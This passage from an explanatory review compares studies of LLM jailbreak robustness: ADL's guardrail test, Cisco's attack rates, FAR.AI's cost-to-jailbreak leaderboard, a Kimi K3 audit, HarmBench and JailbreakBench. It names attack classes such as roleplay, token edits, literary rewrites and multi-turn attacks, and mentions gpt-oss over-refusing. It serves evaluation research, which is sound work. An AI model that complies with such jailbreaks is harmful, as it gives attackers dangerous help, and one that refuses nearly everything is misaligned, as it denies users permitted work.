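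Only one of the index's five evaluations is Artificial Analysis' own adversarial test, and the overall score averages across that test's techniques. The index therefore doesn't measure robustness to token edits or roleplay separately, and two models with the same score could have opposite weaknesses.

### The Anti-Defamation League's test

*The Safety Divide* is a study by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Its researchers put each of 10 prompts to 17 open-weight models 10 times, collecting 1,700 replies. The prompts covered antisemitic tropes, Holocaust denial, explosives and illegal guns, and some were framed as a student's question or a request for part of a book. The researchers also tested two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, for comparison.

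ADL searched the replies for harmful keywords and for phrases that signal refusal or evasion (such as "for educational purposes only"), then combined the three rates into a guardrail score. Keywords such as "bomb" and "weapon" can also appear in a refusal that explains what the model won't do. ADL tried to reduce such misclassifications by using human review and focusing on unambiguous terms, but acknowledges that some may remain.

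Among the open-weight models that ADL ranked, Phi-4 scored highest, with 84 out of 100, and Gemma-3 scored lowest, with 57. GPT-4o scored 94. GPT-5 scored 75, below Phi-4, and 26% of its replies counted as harmful. ADL suggests GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o because OpenAI designed it to give partial, safe answers where GPT-4o would refuse. If so, a keyword search may have penalised some careful answers.

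The open-weight model gpt-oss 20B got the highest score, 99, but ADL left it out of most results because it refused nearly everything. Excessive refusal is a reasonable concern, but the test included no harmless requests that could show whether gpt-oss refuses too much in general. ADL also judged that models should ideally always refuse five of the ten prompts. The conclusion that open-weight models fall short therefore depends partly on leaving out the one that scored best.

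In Cisco's single-prompt tests, attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time against Phi-4 and 15.3% against Gemma 3, the same order as in ADL's test. In Cisco's multi-turn tests the order reversed, with success rates of 54.2% against Phi-4 and 25.9% against Gemma 3. Cisco and ADL may also have used different sizes of Gemma 3.

ADL's results can't isolate the effect of roleplay because the prompts with a student or book framing have no plain versions to compare with. The test also includes no token edits. With ten prompts, a single topic can change the average a lot. The prompt about untraceable guns and silencers led to harmful content in 68% of cases, compared with 14% for the prompt asking for Holocaust denial.

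### Are open-weight models less robust?

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that open-weight models are now much cheaper than frontier models and close behind them in ability, but still lag in safety. A joint American and British evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. In a November contest run by the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* team, attackers succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the closed GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of 24 models to break, and 11.4% against the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight family.

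These examples do not establish an average difference. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* found open-weight and closed models broadly similar in safety, with open-weight models notably lower only on biological risks. Closed models also differ greatly among themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000. None of these models has open weights, so something else must explain the more than hundredfold difference in cost.

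Filters may explain some of the differences in results, and testers handle them in different ways. The cloud company Ubicloud excludes any prompt that a provider blocks before it reaches the model, and reports that open-weight models match the leading closed ones on standard benchmarks. Excluding blocked prompts avoids attributing the filter's effect to the model, but it can make the model look worse than it is.

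Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a closed service. The filter blocks 60, and the model refuses 30 of the rest and answers 10. The success rate is 10% for the service as a whole, or 25% (10 out of 40) if the blocked prompts are excluded. Either figure might not be the model's own rate, because nobody knows how it would have responded to the 60 blocked prompts. Its rate could be anywhere from 10%, if it would have refused them all, to 70%, if it would have answered them all. Filters probably catch the most blatant requests, which a model is also likely to refuse, so the true rate may well be nearer the low end.

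To isolate the effect of a model's filter, a test would run the same model with and without it and change nothing else. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) came close. It compared the developer's own service, with the filter and reasoning on, to the official weights on another company's servers, with neither. A difference in results could therefore come from the host, the filter or the reasoning mode. Cisco's Grok result shows that reasoning alone can have a large effect.

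Open-weight models are less protected than closed ones against a determined person, who can run them without filters. The evidence that their refusal training is also weaker is much less consistent. Developers differ widely within both groups, and Qwen 3.5 27B resisted Galisai and colleagues' literary rewrites better than most closed models did. Anyone choosing a model for a product should therefore test it with the filters they plan to use rather than rely on whether it is open or closed.

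Testing with ordinary prompts can also make an open-weight model look much safer than it is in the hands of someone who runs the weights. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but up to 99.4% under an attack that needs more control than an ordinary user message gives.

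### What shared benchmarks standardise

If every tester used the same requests and the same judge, two of the largest differences between studies would disappear. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench, an early attempt at this, in 2024. Conley and Chang describe it as perhaps the most widely adopted framework of its kind, with 510 harmful behaviours and results for 33 models. It supplies a common classifier and fixes the length of the replies it classifies, because a longer reply has more room to become harmful.

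JailbreakBench, which Patrick Chao and colleagues released in the same year, is smaller. It pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless ones on similar topics, so a tester can measure over-refusal too. It also specifies system prompts, chat templates and a judge. It includes an archive of the exact prompts that attacks produced, so other researchers can rerun an attack without rebuilding it from a description in a paper.

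Many studies use only part of a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used 100 HarmBench requests, while Feng and colleagues used 159, so "success rate on HarmBench" can refer to different sets. Testers can also use a different judge, temperature or number of attempts, any of which can change the result.

Both benchmarks standardise the request but let the tester choose the attack. Neither specifies which typos to use and at what rate, or which roles to use and where to put them. Two papers can therefore both report "roleplay on HarmBench" while using wrappers that have almost nothing in common. A useful standard for edits would fix the edit rule, its rate and the part of the prompt it applies to. One for roleplay would fix the wording of the wrapper and whether it goes in the system prompt or the user's message. Each would need a control with the plain request.

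Conley and Chang criticise HarmBench for covering only single-turn exchanges. AILuminate has more than 43,000 prompts but is also single-turn, so a larger collection doesn't solve the problem. Conversations are harder to standardise than single prompts because an adaptive attacker writes different messages to each model. A shared benchmark could fix the attacking model, its instructions and the number of turns, but the conversations would still differ.

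Public requests also become less useful as a test over time, because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. A model may then refuse the familiar wording without having become more robust in general. Private collections such as Cisco's and Gray Swan's avoid this problem, but outsiders can't rerun the test or check whether the requests are harmful.

### From Llama 2 to the models of late 2026

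Much of the detailed evidence on refusals comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Vicuna from 2023. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, which implies roughly three trillion parameters. That is more than 400 times as many as Llama 2 7B. K3.1 Pro also accepts up to a million tokens of context, compared with about 4,000 for Llama 2, so a fictional scenario or conversation can be far longer.

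The basic mechanisms probably carry over to larger and newer models. Large models still read tokens and learn to refuse from a limited set of examples. The refusal direction appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and persona prompts worked on Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models are also vulnerable to unfamiliar framings, since literary rewriting worked on most requests to GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5.

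The rates are a much weaker guide to how other models will behave. Adding a single space to the template had opposite effects on Llama 2 and Vicuna, even though Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama. If two related models of the same size can differ this much, neither can stand in for a model hundreds of times larger with different safety training.

Newer models also differ from older ones in ways that could raise or lower the rates. Most of the recent models in Pratap and colleagues' test refused every published jailbreak, perhaps because developers had trained them on similar ones, so results with old attacks may make new models look safer than they would be against new attacks. Many recent models also reason before they reply, and few of the older experiments tested such models. A larger model may understand a misspelled request better, which could help it recognise the harm but would also make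 any answer it gives more useful.

Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability and the computing power used to train it, according to a 2024 analysis by Richard Ren and colleagues that Conley and Chang cite. A newer model's better score can therefore reflect greater ability instead of better safeguards. The same analysis found that scores on tests in which the attack adapts to the model are less closely tied to ability, which is a reason to prefer these tests for comparing models of very different sizes.

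The same jailbreak success rate can also be more dangerous in a more capable model. In the evaluation NIST published, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 could fail to refuse just as often and still give an attacker very little help.

Few researchers have the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, so many rely on hosted copies. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted copies of six open-weight models with copies the firm ran itself. Twenty-four of the hosted copies scored significantly lower on tests of tool use, scientific reasoning and long documents. Providers may store the weights at lower precision, limit the length of replies or introduce bugs.

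The index measures accuracy, so it doesn't show that refusals change from one host to another. But Vega and colleagues found that 4-bit weights made most of the small models they tested less safe, and a limit on reply length could cut off an answer before it becomes harmful. Two tests of "Kimi K3" on different hosts may therefore test slightly different models.

The mechanisms found in small models are best treated as hypotheses to test on large ones. Little of this testing has been done for token edits. For example, the largest model in Sarabamoun's comparison of character-level attacks had 32 billion parameters. Studies of roleplay and fiction include larger models, but the newest and largest models have been tested the least.

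### Two figures for Phi-4

Phi-4 makes a good worked example because both Cisco and ADL tested it with single prompts. Cisco's attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time. In ADL's test the model refused 63% of the time, so 37% of its replies were not refusals. Someone who treats every non-refusal as a successful attack would conclude that Phi-4 did six times worse in ADL's test. Before ranking or combining the two figures, a reader would need to check the following settings:

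| Setting | Cisco | ADL | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Phi-4 | Phi-4 | Apparently |
| Host and precision | Hosted or local, not given by model | Hosted, precision not given | Unknown |
| System prompt, template and temperature | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| Filters | Not known to the testers | Not given | Unknown |
| Requests | 1,024 from a private collection | 10, mostly on antisemitism and extremism | No |
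| Attack class | Many techniques | Direct questions and a few framings | No |
| Turns | One | One | Yes |
| Replies per prompt | One | Ten, averaged | Yes |
| Judge | Language model | Keywords and some human review | No |
| What the figure counts | Replies that broke a safety rule | Replies without a refusal | No |

ADL averaged its ten replies, so both figures estimate what happens on a single attempt, and the number of replies does not prevent a comparison. For models that can reason before answering, the reasoning mode would also need to match.

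The last row probably explains much of the gap. ADL's guardrail score combines the refusal rate with the shares of replies free of harmful keywords and of evasive phrases. Phi-4's refusal rate was 63%, so to reach 84 overall, it must have done better than 84 on the other two parts taken together. Its rate of harmful content was therefore probably well below 37%, though no lower than 5%, the best rate among the open-weight models that ADL ranked. That would put it much nearer to Cisco's 6.3%.

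Chance is unlikely to explain the rest of the difference. Cisco's figure has a 95% interval of about 5% to 8%. ADL's figure is best treated as a result from ten prompts, which gives an interval of roughly 15% to 66%, so the two intervals don't overlap. Even ADL's wide interval is valid only if ADL drew its ten prompts at random from a larger population, but its researchers wrote them to cover particular topics.

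Even if the reported settings matched, the tests could still differ in details that neither organisation reports. In Brittlebench, small formatting changes altered the ranking of models on ordinary questions, and an everyday system prompt can shift refusal rates by tens of percentage points. The most reliable way to compare the figures is to run both sets of prompts through one setup and score the replies with one judge. Of the two organisations, only Cisco could do this, because ADL's ten prompts are public and Cisco's are not.
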